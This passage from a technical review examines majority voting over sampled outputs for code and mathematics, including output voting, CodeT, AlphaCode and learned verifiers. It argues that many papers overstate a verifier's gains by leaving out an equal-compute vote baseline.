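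Voting on program text did not beat taking a single valid program in one test, even after the text was standardised. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, drew 50 programs per problem from each of three Gemini models on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. They gave the variables standard names, removed the documentation and voted by counting programs with the same structure. This vote scored 95.7%, 94.5% and 90.9% for the three models, while taking the first valid program from an earlier batch scored 97.0%, 96.3% and 90.9%.

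### Counting outputs

*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) sets out a simple form of output voting:

1. Sample n programs from a language model.
2. Ask a model for m test inputs, without the correct outputs.
3. Run every program on every input in an isolated environment.
4. Group the programs whose outputs match on all m inputs.
5. Return any program from the largest group, or no program if that group holds less than a chosen share of the n.

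This takes n + m calls to a language model and n × m program runs. Jiang and colleagues report that 2,500 runs per problem took 10 to 30 seconds, compared with 90 to 700 seconds for the language model. An output vote therefore takes little more time than generating the programs.

Suppose a problem asks for the second-largest distinct value in a list, or −1 if there is none. A model writes six programs, and we run them on three inputs.

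| Programs | What they do | [3, 1, 2] | [5, 5, 4] | [7] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Sort the list and take the second-largest entry | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 and 5 | Remove repeated values first | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 6 | Remove repeated values but don't check the length | 2 | 4 | crash |

The correct outputs are 2, 4 and −1. Programs 1 to 3 form the largest group, but all three mishandle repeated values, so the vote returns a wrong program. A common misreading of a mathematics problem causes the same failure. Without the middle input, programs 1 to 5 would form one group, and a random pick from it would be correct 40% of the time.

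Some rules also give credit for partial agreement. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, write oᵢₖ for the output of program i on input k and give each program the score

S(i) = Σ_{j≠i} Σₖ 1{oᵢₖ = oⱼₖ}

Every program that fails on any input is discarded first, which removes program 6. Programs 1 to 3 then score 10 each, and programs 4 and 5 score 9. If the two successful runs of program 6 also counted, programs 1 to 5 would all score 11, so the treatment of crashes can decide a close vote.

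How a vote treats crashes matters even more when a model writes the inputs, because some of those inputs break the problem's rules and crash correct programs. Jiang and colleagues tested a vote that discarded every program that crashed. It scored between 39% and 77% on HumanEval+ and on MBPP+, another set of short Python problems. Their own output vote, which treats crashes as part of a program's behaviour, scored between 91% and 99%. They use the name "majority voting" only for the vote that discards crashed programs, so the lead of 19 to 52 points in their abstract is over a vote badly weakened by that rule. The rules that scored higher also count agreement between programs.

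### From AlphaCode to universal self-consistency

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) grouped programs by their outputs for a different purpose, to avoid wasting submissions on programs that behave identically. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, could draw millions of programs per problem but submit at most ten. It first ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them. Thousands could still remain, so the researchers trained a second model to write more test inputs and grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on these inputs, which could help to separate programs even when invalid. If a system can submit only one program, picking it from the largest group amounts to a majority vote.

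A month later, Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, used agreement to choose a single program. Their method, minimum Bayes risk selection, picks the candidate with the smallest total loss against all the samples:

p̂ = argminₚ Σ_q ℓ(p, q)

The loss ℓ(p, q) is 0 if programs p and q give the same output on every test input, and 1 otherwise. A program that fails to run counts as different from every other program. If a program runs, its total loss is the number of samples minus the size of its group, the set of programs with the same outputs. Programs in the largest group therefore have the smallest total loss, so with this loss the method is equivalent to voting on outputs.

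Shi and colleagues drew 25 samples per problem from Codex and usually ran them on only one input. On Spider, a test of database queries, their method reached 63.6% accuracy, compared with 50.8% for greedy decoding. It also beat selection by the model's own probabilities. Choosing the program whose text overlapped most with the others worked fairly well, so voting can use similarity between programs even when their texts don't match exactly. The comparison did not include a trained verifier.

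In CodeT, which Bei Chen and colleagues published later in 2022, a model writes complete tests, with expected outputs as well as inputs. CodeT ranks programs by their agreement with these tests and with one another. But the expected outputs are guesses. If the model that wrote programs 1 to 3 in the example also wrote the test "[5, 5, 4] gives 5", those programs would pass it despite their bug.

Universal self-consistency, proposed by Xinyun Chen and colleagues in 2023, shows a language model all the responses and asks for the most consistent one. It doesn't run any code, so it also works on free text. Lee and colleagues tested it on seven reasoning benchmarks, none involving code, with five responses per question and Llama-3.1-8B as the selector. Compared with a random choice, it raised average accuracy from 68.4% to 69.4% on responses from GPT-4o and from 43.4% to 48.4% on responses from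 Llama-3.1-8B. They don't report results for ordinary majority voting. This kind of prompting did worse than counting answers in Qi and colleagues' mathematics experiment, so it is a poor substitute where answers can be counted.

### Better inputs and harder problems

The choice of test inputs affects an output vote more than the counting rule does. Jiang and colleagues kept the same 100 programs per problem and changed only the inputs. With programs from Gemini 3 Flash, three counting rules scored about 86% using the examples in the problem statement and about 89% using random inputs. They scored 94% to 96% when a model wrote the inputs directly, and 97% to 98% when it first listed categories of input such as "an empty list". For any one source of inputs, the three rules were within 1.4 points of each other.

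These benchmarks are too easy to show how much voting improves on a single sample. On MBPP+, Jiang and colleagues chose among 50 programs by voting on their outputs. The vote beat the first valid program in only two of nine settings, tied in two and lost in five. On average, at least 38 of the 50 programs behaved identically.

LiveCodeBench leaves more room for improvement. Launer and colleagues drew 64 programs per problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A single program was right 30.8% of the time and the output vote 41.2%. Coverage, the most that perfect selection could reach, was 48.9%, so the vote achieved more than half of the possible gain. But Launer and colleagues ran the programs on the benchmark's own test inputs, including hidden ones that a user would not have.

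In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), a vote with 16 of the benchmark's inputs was far more accurate than one with 64 random inputs. (This is a different group from the Ma and Zhang who studied overrides.) Random inputs rarely include the unusual cases that separate a correct program from a nearly correct one. A user with only random inputs should therefore expect a smaller gain than Launer and colleagues found.

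Even with good inputs, voting can't select a correct program from a small group. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) sorted LiveCodeBench problems by how common the correct behaviour was among programs from Qwen3-8B. Launer and colleagues' voting rule did well when the correct group was the largest, much worse when it was second, and failed when it was third or lower. Yoshiyama and colleagues proposed training the model separately for each problem, on simpler exercises that it writes itself. This solved some problems where the correct group was third or lower, but did slightly worse than the vote when the correct group was the largest. Training also changes the model that writes the programs, so the two methods don't select from the same samples.

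### Tests with known outputs

An output vote and a learned score both depend on what a model has learned. A test with a known correct output adds evidence from outside the model, so any gain from such tests should be counted separately from a learned verifier's gain. In the six-program example, knowing that [5, 5, 4] should give 4 would rule out every program in the majority.

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) combines such evidence with a vote on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a program must turn one coloured grid into another. Each puzzle comes with solved examples. The method groups programs by their output grids on the test and gives each group the weight

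weight = count + 1000 × accuracy on the solved examples

With three examples, getting one more right counts as much as about 333 votes, so the vote count matters mostly when choosing between groups that fit the examples equally well.

Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a program is correct when a system samples very many programs. The AlphaCode researchers hand-checked one passing program for each of 50 problems that a 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved with a million samples per problem. With about 12 tests per problem, 62% of these programs were wrong. The figure was 4% after the researchers added generated tests, which brought the average to about 200 per problem, and removed problems with too few tests.

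When correct programs are rare, wrong programs that pass the available tests can outnumber them, as in best-of-N with an imperfect verifier. An output vote among the programs that pass can still help if the wrong ones fail in different ways. Yoshiyama and colleagues first discard programs that fail the tests, then vote among the rest.

### Learned scores against output votes

Ma and colleagues made the fullest comparison between a learned score and an output vote on the same programs. They drew 64 programs per problem from each of two Qwen3 models and tested the selection rules on five sets of contest problems. The learned score came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model with 8 billion parameters.

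For the output vote, a language model wrote short programs that generated 512 random inputs. On each input, every program that produced the most common output got one point, and the program with the most points won. In the six-program example, the first five programs would tie under this rule.

The table shows the results for programs from the larger model, Qwen3-235B.

| Selection rule, 64 programs | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
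|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random program | 75.4 | 74.7 | 37.1 | 23.6 | 39.7 |
| Reward model | 73.6 | 74.9 | 34.9 | 22.0 | 34.4 |
| CodeT | 80.4 | 79.2 | 40.6 | 27.4 | 46.9 |
| Output vote, random inputs | 82.2 | 78.9 | 44.2 | 29.7 | 45.4 |
| Output vote, inputs from a trained model | 84.1 | 82.9 | 48.6 | 31.2 | 50.9 |

The output vote with random inputs beat the reward model by 2.4 to 11.0 points in all ten comparisons across both generators. In seven of them, the reward model did worse than a random choice. With only eight programs per problem, the reward model was never more than 0.2 points below a random choice, so the larger pool made its selections worse, as it did for several verifiers in mathematics.

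This is strong evidence against using this reward model, but weaker evidence against learned verifiers for code in general, because Ma and colleagues tested only one, a general model not trained to judge contest programs. In mathematics, many public reward models did worse than majority voting, but some with better training beat it.

The output vote with random inputs scored above CodeT on USACO, OJBench and ICPC-Eval with both generators, but slightly below it on LiveCodeBench. Ma and colleagues point out that working out the correct output for a hard contest problem can be as difficult as solving it. The vote needs only inputs, which are easier to write.

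Their own method trains a 30-billion-parameter model to find inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs. The model receives the problem and two candidates, can run code, and writes a program that generates an input. In reinforcement learning, it gets a reward of 1 if the candidates' outputs differ on this input, 0 if they match, and −1 if the input is invalid. The vote, not the model, decides which candidate is correct.

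The vote was more accurate with these inputs than with random ones in all ten comparisons, by 0.8 to 6.3 points, though the smallest differences amount to only one or two problems. Both methods used 512 inputs, but the trained model used more compute because it runs a separate session of several turns for each input. With only 64 of its inputs, the vote still scored 82.4% on LiveCodeBench, close to the 82.9% with 512. The most successful learned model in this experiment therefore improved the vote instead of replacing it.

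Launer and colleagues compared their output vote with GenCluster, which groups programs by output and then has a language model judge the groups in a tournament. With 64 programs from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GenCluster raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 37.7% to 52.7%. Launer and colleagues report that their vote matched or beat GenCluster across the models they tested, without calls to a judge. The judging therefore seems to have added little once the programs had been run.

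### Trained selectors for code

Toshniwal and colleagues tested their two trained 1.7B selectors, one for mathematics and one for code, on LiveCodeBench with eight programs per problem.

| Generator | Single program | Selector trained on code | Selector trained on mathematics | Untrained 8B selector | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.5 | 36.8 | 36.5 | 41.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.0 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 56.1 | 66.3 |
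| Qwen3-8B | 55.8 | 56.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 | 67.0 |

The selector trained on code gained 3.4 points over a single program with the smallest generator, but only 0.7 with the other two, about the size of the reported variation between runs. With the smallest generator, it closed 28% of the gap between a single program and coverage. The selector trained on mathematics closed about 80% of the corresponding gap on AIME 2024. An untrained 8B model chose programs better than both trained selectors with all three generators.

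Toshniwal and colleagues give two reasons for the smaller and less reliable gains in code. Their training labels came from unit tests, which can pass a program with a bug and can fail a correct program for technical reasons. Comparing programs also requires attention to the algorithm, unusual inputs and running time. Toshniwal and colleagues mark majority voting as not applicable to code, although they could have taken a vote over the programs' outputs. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether either trained selector would beat such a vote.

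Studies of Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits, leave the same question open. *The Cream Rises to the Top* (2025) reports that a learned ranker beat CodeT by 5.8% to 16.2% when choosing among five candidates, but it did not include an output vote as a baseline. CodeT used five generated tests per candidate, so a learned score can beat executed tests when the tests are few and their expected outputs are guesses. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) recommends obtaining the test results and the model's judgment separately and combining them only in the final ranking. A judge that has seen the test results bases its verdict partly on them, so it adds less new information.

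Of these studies, only those by Ma and colleagues and by Launer and colleagues compare a learned score or a model judge with an output vote on the same programs. Shu's tests on code used an answer key to replace a single vote. There is therefore much less evidence for majority voting in code than in mathematics, although the direct comparisons favour the vote.

None of these experiments covers repository repair, where a model fixes a bug in a large software project. Output voting is harder there because an input may be the state of a whole system instead of a list or a number. The project's existing tests also provide independent evidence of which candidates work, so a fair evaluation of a learned verifier would first discard the candidates that fail them, then compare the verifier with a random choice and an output vote among the rest.

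### Outputs that no vote fits

Some problems have many correct outputs. In the game CountDown, a player must reach a target by combining given numbers with arithmetic, using each number once. To make 24 from 1, 2, 3 and 4, a player can write 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 or (1 + 2 + 3) × 4. Voting on the expressions would split the votes among correct solutions, while voting on their stated values would only show that most attempts give 24 as the result.

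Voting on outputs has the same difficulty with contest problems that accept any valid arrangement, because correct programs can print different ones. When Ma and colleagues built their training data, they discarded test inputs on which too many reference solutions disagreed, partly because such disagreement often indicates that a problem has several valid answers.

A computer can check a CountDown solution exactly, so there is no need to vote or train a verifier. The fair baseline is to draw many attempts and return any that passes the check, which makes accuracy equal to coverage. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, used this baseline to test models that search for a solution within one long response, backtracking at dead ends. At equal compute, many short attempts with a checker beat the long search on CountDown but lost to it on Sudoku. A standard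 Sudoku has only one solution, so a vote could count completed grids, but checking a grid against the rules is easier and more reliable.

Formal proofs also have an exact checker, and the same baseline applies. Proofs in ordinary language have neither a checker nor final answers to count. A new verifier for such proofs should at least beat a random choice from the same candidates. It should also beat a model without verifier training that uses the same number of tokens to choose among them, either by judging each proof or by universal self-consistency.

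Another possible baseline is a vote by similarity. Launer and colleagues tested one such method, which turned each program from Qwen3-4B-Thinking into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then chose the program closest on average to the others. It raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 37.7% to 48.1% without running any code. The method can also be applied to proofs, but it might work less well there because two proofs can be very similar even if one contains a fatal error.

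## How leaving out the vote inflates a verifier's reported gain

Suppose a paper reports that choosing among 32 solutions with a verifier raised accuracy from 52% to 69%. A reader may credit all 17 points to the verifier. But anyone who runs it has already generated 32 solutions, and counting their final answers costs almost nothing. The gain therefore has two parts:

method − pass@1 = (vote − pass@1) + (method − vote)

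The first part needs no verifier, so only the second measures what the verifier adds.

On AIME 2025, Montgomery and colleagues found that pessimistic verification, which combines verifier scores with vote counts, scored 17.2 points above a single sample. Majority voting alone gained 14.7 points, so the verifier added 2.5. Best-of-N with the same verifier scores beat a single sample by 8.9 points but scored 5.8 points below majority voting. Leaving out the vote would have made this 5.8-point loss look like an 8.9-point gain.

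| Test, 32 samples | Vote minus one sample | Pessimistic verification minus vote | Best-of-N minus one sample | Best-of-N minus vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +16.4 | +2.1 | +12.1 | −4.3 |
| AIME 2025 | +14.7 | +2.5 | +8.9 | −5.8 |
| LiveBench Math | +4.9 | +0.8 | +2.0 | −2.9 |
| GPQA | +6.6 | +2.1 | +7.0 | +0.4 |

On these four tests, the verifier accounted for between 11% and 24% of the total gain. Its share can be larger with fewer samples. With four samples on AIME 2024, the combined rules raised accuracy from 66.8% to 79.7%, which Montgomery and colleagues describe as matching DeepSeek-R1. The vote alone reached 76.0%, so the verifier accounted for 3.7 of the 12.9 points, or 29%.

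One could also credit the verifier first. On AIME 2025, best-of-N would then account for 8.9 points of the gain and adding the vote counts for the other 8.3. Either order is arithmetically valid because the two signals overlap. Crediting the vote first fits the choice a user faces, since the samples already exist and the verifier takes extra compute.

A paper can also include a majority vote that is weaker than it should be, or compare the vote with a method that uses far more compute.

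### A vote between two samples

A majority vote over two samples, with ties broken at random, has the same expected accuracy as a single sample, pass@1. If the two answers agree, the vote returns that answer, and if they differ, it returns one of them at random. In both cases, the result is the same as picking one of the two samples at random.

A verifier can easily beat this baseline. Let d be the share of problems on which exactly one of the two samples is correct, and v the share of those on which the verifier picks the correct one. Its gain over the vote is

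d · (v − ½)

If d is 20% and v is 64%, the gain is 2.8 points, although this verifier is not much better than a coin toss.

Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, tested a verifier small enough for a phone. It consists of one extra layer on the generator, a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. After each solution, the software adds a short question about whether it is correct, and the extra layer turns the model's internal state into a score that weights the solution's vote. The table gives the results on MATH500, where the greedy answer scored 71.0%.

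| Samples | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 75.1 | 76.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 76.6 | 77.5 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 77.5 | 78.2 | 0.7 |

With two samples, the plain vote scored 70.0%, about the same as one sample and slightly below the greedy answer, while the verifier-weighted vote scored 72.7%. As Bondarenko and colleagues explain, a plain vote can't choose between two answers that disagree. The verifier's lead was largest with two samples and shrank to 0.7 points with eight, or three to four problems out of 500.

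The paper nevertheless states that the weighted vote with eight samples improved on "the baselines" by 10%. This is true only of the greedy answer, which scored 71.0, 7.2 points below the weighted vote. The plain vote alone accounts for 6.5 of those points.

The verifier may still be worth having, because it reuses computations from generating the solution and adds very little work. A weighted vote over six samples was as accurate as a plain vote over eight. However, saving two samples matters less on a phone, because moving data from memory limits generation speed and the phone can generate several solutions in parallel with little extra time.

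### Equal samples but unequal compute

Singhi and colleagues' tests of generative verifiers showed that a comparison on the same samples can leave out most of the compute. A discriminative verifier can also use a lot of compute if it is much larger than the generator. When the Qwen team used two 72B verifiers to score eight solutions from a 7B generator, scoring with either one took about as much arithmetic as generating 80 more solutions. The better verifier beat an eight-sample vote by 3.1 points, but the team did not compare it with a vote over 90 samples, which would have used about the same compute.

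The result also depends on whether a paper measures computation by the number of operations or by elapsed time, because a model can process many input tokens at once but must generate output tokens one at a time.

Even comparisons described as equal-budget need checking. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026, a different group from Jiang, Yi and Zhu) tests a method that has no learned verifier. For each problem, a model first practises on similar questions, with the majority vote standing in for the correct answer. It is told whether its answer matches the vote, writes feedback to itself, and then attempts the original problem. A vote over eight parallel attempts decides the final answer.

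Jiang and colleagues compare one round of this method with a baseline they call best-of-N, under what they describe as a fixed token budget. The baseline draws 16 solutions and uses a process reward model, but according to the appendix it selects its answer by majority voting, so it is unclear whether the reward model's scores affected the answer. If they did not, the baseline is plain majority voting. It scored 69.6% on MATH500 and 43.4% on AMC problems, compared with 71.0% and 53.0% for the new method.

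The amounts of compute may not have been equal either. The compute that the paper reports for the method equals 24 responses of average length, which is consistent with eight attempts of three responses each. Sixteen solutions would use as many tokens only if they were 50% longer on average. In another comparison at similar compute, a 72B model votes over two samples, which doubles its compute without raising its expected accuracy.

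The paper's largest claim is a 137.59% improvement on AIME 2024, from 7.9% to 18.8%. The 7.9% is the model's unaided accuracy, not the accuracy of a majority vote over its answers. Other figures in the paper suggest that voting could explain much of the gain. The majority votes used as practice labels were right 16.6% of the time on AIME 2024 and 20.0% of the time on AIME 2025, where the full method's accuracy was 14.4%. The label and method accuracies are not directly comparable, because the labels are for the practice questions, some of which may occur more often than others.

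### Equivalent answers that fail to match

A vote also loses accuracy when the software treats equivalent answers as different. Suppose 60% of a model's samples are correct but are split evenly among six ways of writing the answer. Each version gets 10% of the votes, so a wrong answer with 15% would win.

*Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) gives an example from GPQA. The question asks how fast a particle's spin oscillates in a magnetic field, and the correct answer is γB. Six of ten samples gave this answer, but some spelled out "gamma", some used a symbol, and some added remarks such as "Wait, let me double-check". All ten strings were different, so the vote was a ten-way tie.

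The method uses no learned verifier. It turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averages the lists, and returns the answer closest to the average. With Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, it scored 65.8%, compared with 52.8% for the majority vote. But the greedy answer scored 65.0%, so most of the 13-point lead came from avoiding a failure in the vote.

That failure is suspicious, because GSM8K's answers are whole numbers and should be easy to match. In Chegini and Feizi's experiment, an even smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 74.0% on GSM8K with an eight-sample vote. Nguyen and colleagues sampled at a high temperature and kept every output, including empty and malformed ones, which probably explains much of the loss. With Llama-3.2-3B, their vote scored 16.1% on a four-option formal logic test, where guessing would score about 25%, so there was probably a fault in how the software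 read the answers. With Cohere's larger Command A model, the new method's average lead over the vote was only 1.2 points.

The same fault can inflate a verifier's gain over the vote. If the marking program accepts both 1/2 and 0.5 but the vote counts them as different answers, best-of-N gets credit for either form, while votes for the correct answer are split between the two. Experimenters can avoid this by using the same test of equivalence for voting and marking. Montgomery and colleagues marked their verifier's training solutions with Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer and checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal. Such a program could also group equivalent answers before a vote.

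### Verifiers compared only with one another

Some papers compare a new verifier only with other verifiers and a single sample. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained a process reward model that allows for mistakes the generator later corrects. Let p be the probability that the reasoning so far contains no unresolved error. The model estimates the chance a that the next step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and the chance b that it repairs faulty reasoning. The updated probability is

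p_new = p · (1 − a) + (1 − p) · b

For example, if p is 0.9, a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, the new value is 0.65. The value after the last step is the score for the whole solution.

Gan and colleagues tested best-of-N on MATH500 with six generators and averaged the results over pools of 8 to 128 samples. Their verifier averaged 74.4%, compared with 74.1% for Qwen's 7B process reward model and 64.4% for a single sample. The main results omit the majority vote, so it is unclear how much of the 10-point gain needed a verifier, and the share could be small. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' experiment, a vote over 100 samples raised Llama 3.3 70B on MATH500 by 5.0 points, from 78.0% to 83.0%. Gan and colleagues' verifier raised the same generator by 7.1 points, from 69.0% to 76.1%. The comparison is only a rough guide because the different starting scores show that the set-ups differed.

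Averaging over pool sizes also hides whether best-of-N got worse as the pool grew, as it did with several verifiers in mathematics.

DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one of the generators, scored only 51.6% with a single sample, although Bondarenko and colleagues measured 92% on the same test for an older 7B DeepSeek model. Perhaps a length limit cut off many solutions, or the software failed to extract their answers. If so, part of the verifier's 11.7-point gain with this generator may come from avoiding unreadable solutions, which a vote that ignored blank answers would also avoid.

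Gan and colleagues also used their verifier to guide a smaller generator, which makes the verifier's strength a confounding factor. With a 4B verifier, Qwen3-1.7B scored between 76.0% and 79.8% on MATH500, compared with 65.8% for a single sample. But a single sample from Qwen3-4B, the model they built the verifier on, scored 77.4% in their best-of-N experiment. As in Ma and Zhang's tests with stronger helpers, letting the larger model solve the problems might work about as well.

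Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trained a verifier called PRISM to give fewer high scores to wrong steps. They report accuracy gains of up to 33% for "best-of-N", but their procedure is a weighted vote. They define plain majority voting in an appendix, but their discussion compares PRISM only with other verifiers. Because each verifier is used in the same procedure, the comparison can show which one gives more useful scores, but it doesn't show that any of them improves on plain majority voting.

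The label also matters for their theory. They prove that the verifier's mistaken approvals limit best-of-N's accuracy at large N, as described earlier, but a weighted vote need not have this limit. Suppose 30% of samples are correct, no wrong answer has more than 25%, and the verifier approves every correct solution and 60% of the wrong ones. With many samples, best-of-N is then right 42% of the time. A plain vote with no verifier approaches 100%, as does a weighted vote if the approvals are spread evenly over the wrong answers.

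### Ten examples

The table applies these checks to ten papers from 2025 and 2026. The papers are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each fault is. The last two have no learned verifier of their own but illustrate problems with the baseline.

| Paper | Vote on the same samples | Equal compute | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The main conclusion, that the vote wins at small budgets |
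| Montgomery and colleagues | Yes | Nearly | A lead of 0.8 to 2.5 points for pessimistic verification |
| Bondarenko and colleagues | Yes | Nearly | A lead of 0.7 points with eight samples, not 10% |
| The Qwen team | Yes | No | The new verifiers' lead on the same samples; unknown at equal compute |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Yes | No | A large lead, unless it depends on an answer key |
| Toshniwal and colleagues | Yes | No | Probably the lead on HMMT; uncertain on AIME |
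| Gan and colleagues | Not in the main results | No | A narrow lead over other verifiers; unknown against the vote |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Defined, but no result discussed | No | Fewer approvals of wrong steps; unknown against the vote |
| Jiang and colleagues | No; a separate baseline may be a vote | Claimed, but doubtful | A lead of 1.4 points on MATH500 and more on AMC, if the budgets were equal |
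| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes, but equivalent answers split | Nearly | A better way to match free-form answers |

### When the vote is not the right test

Researchers can reasonably compare verifiers on the same solutions to learn which training method works better, but this doesn't show whether the winner is worth using. In the Qwen team's comparison, nine reward models did worse than a plain majority vote. If a table had included only those nine, the best would have led the worst by 3.3 points, and readers would not have seen that the vote beat them all.

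Verifiers are also used in training, where the right baseline is the same training without the verifier. In reinforcement learning, if every attempt at a problem is wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Step scores can still separate better attempts from worse ones. Gan and colleagues used their verifier only in such cases and averaged 65.4% on six tests, against 63.0% for the same training without it. Agrawal and colleagues also used PRISM in training, where accuracy on GSM8K reached 42.5%, compared with 31.2% for another verifier, but their results table has no row for training without a verifier.

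Choosing answers and finding errors can be quite separate skills, as the Qwen team's tests also showed. When Gan and colleagues trained their model without step labels, its best-of-N accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but its score for locating errors on ProcessBench fell by 9.6.

When a verifier guides a model step by step, comparing it with a vote over ordinary samples doesn't test how well it judges steps. But a user deciding whether to use the verifier would still want to know what a vote achieves with the same compute. If a system can decline to answer, its precision should be compared with that of another rule that answers the same share of questions, as in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

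### What a paper should report

For a verifier that chooses among finished answers, a few numbers are enough to separate its contribution from the vote's. Experimenters can calculate most of them from the samples and scores they already have.

- Pass@1 at the temperature used for sampling, along with the accuracy of the greedy answer.
- The accuracy of the majority vote and of the new method on the same samples, for every N up to the largest. The paper should state how the vote handles ties, blank answers and equivalent expressions.
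- Coverage at each N, which limits what any selector could add.
- The total compute of the new method, including verification, and the vote's accuracy with the same total.
- The numbers of rescues and regressions, and how many different problems they come from.
- If the verifier is larger or stronger than the generator, its own accuracy when it solves the problems, both with one sample and with a vote.
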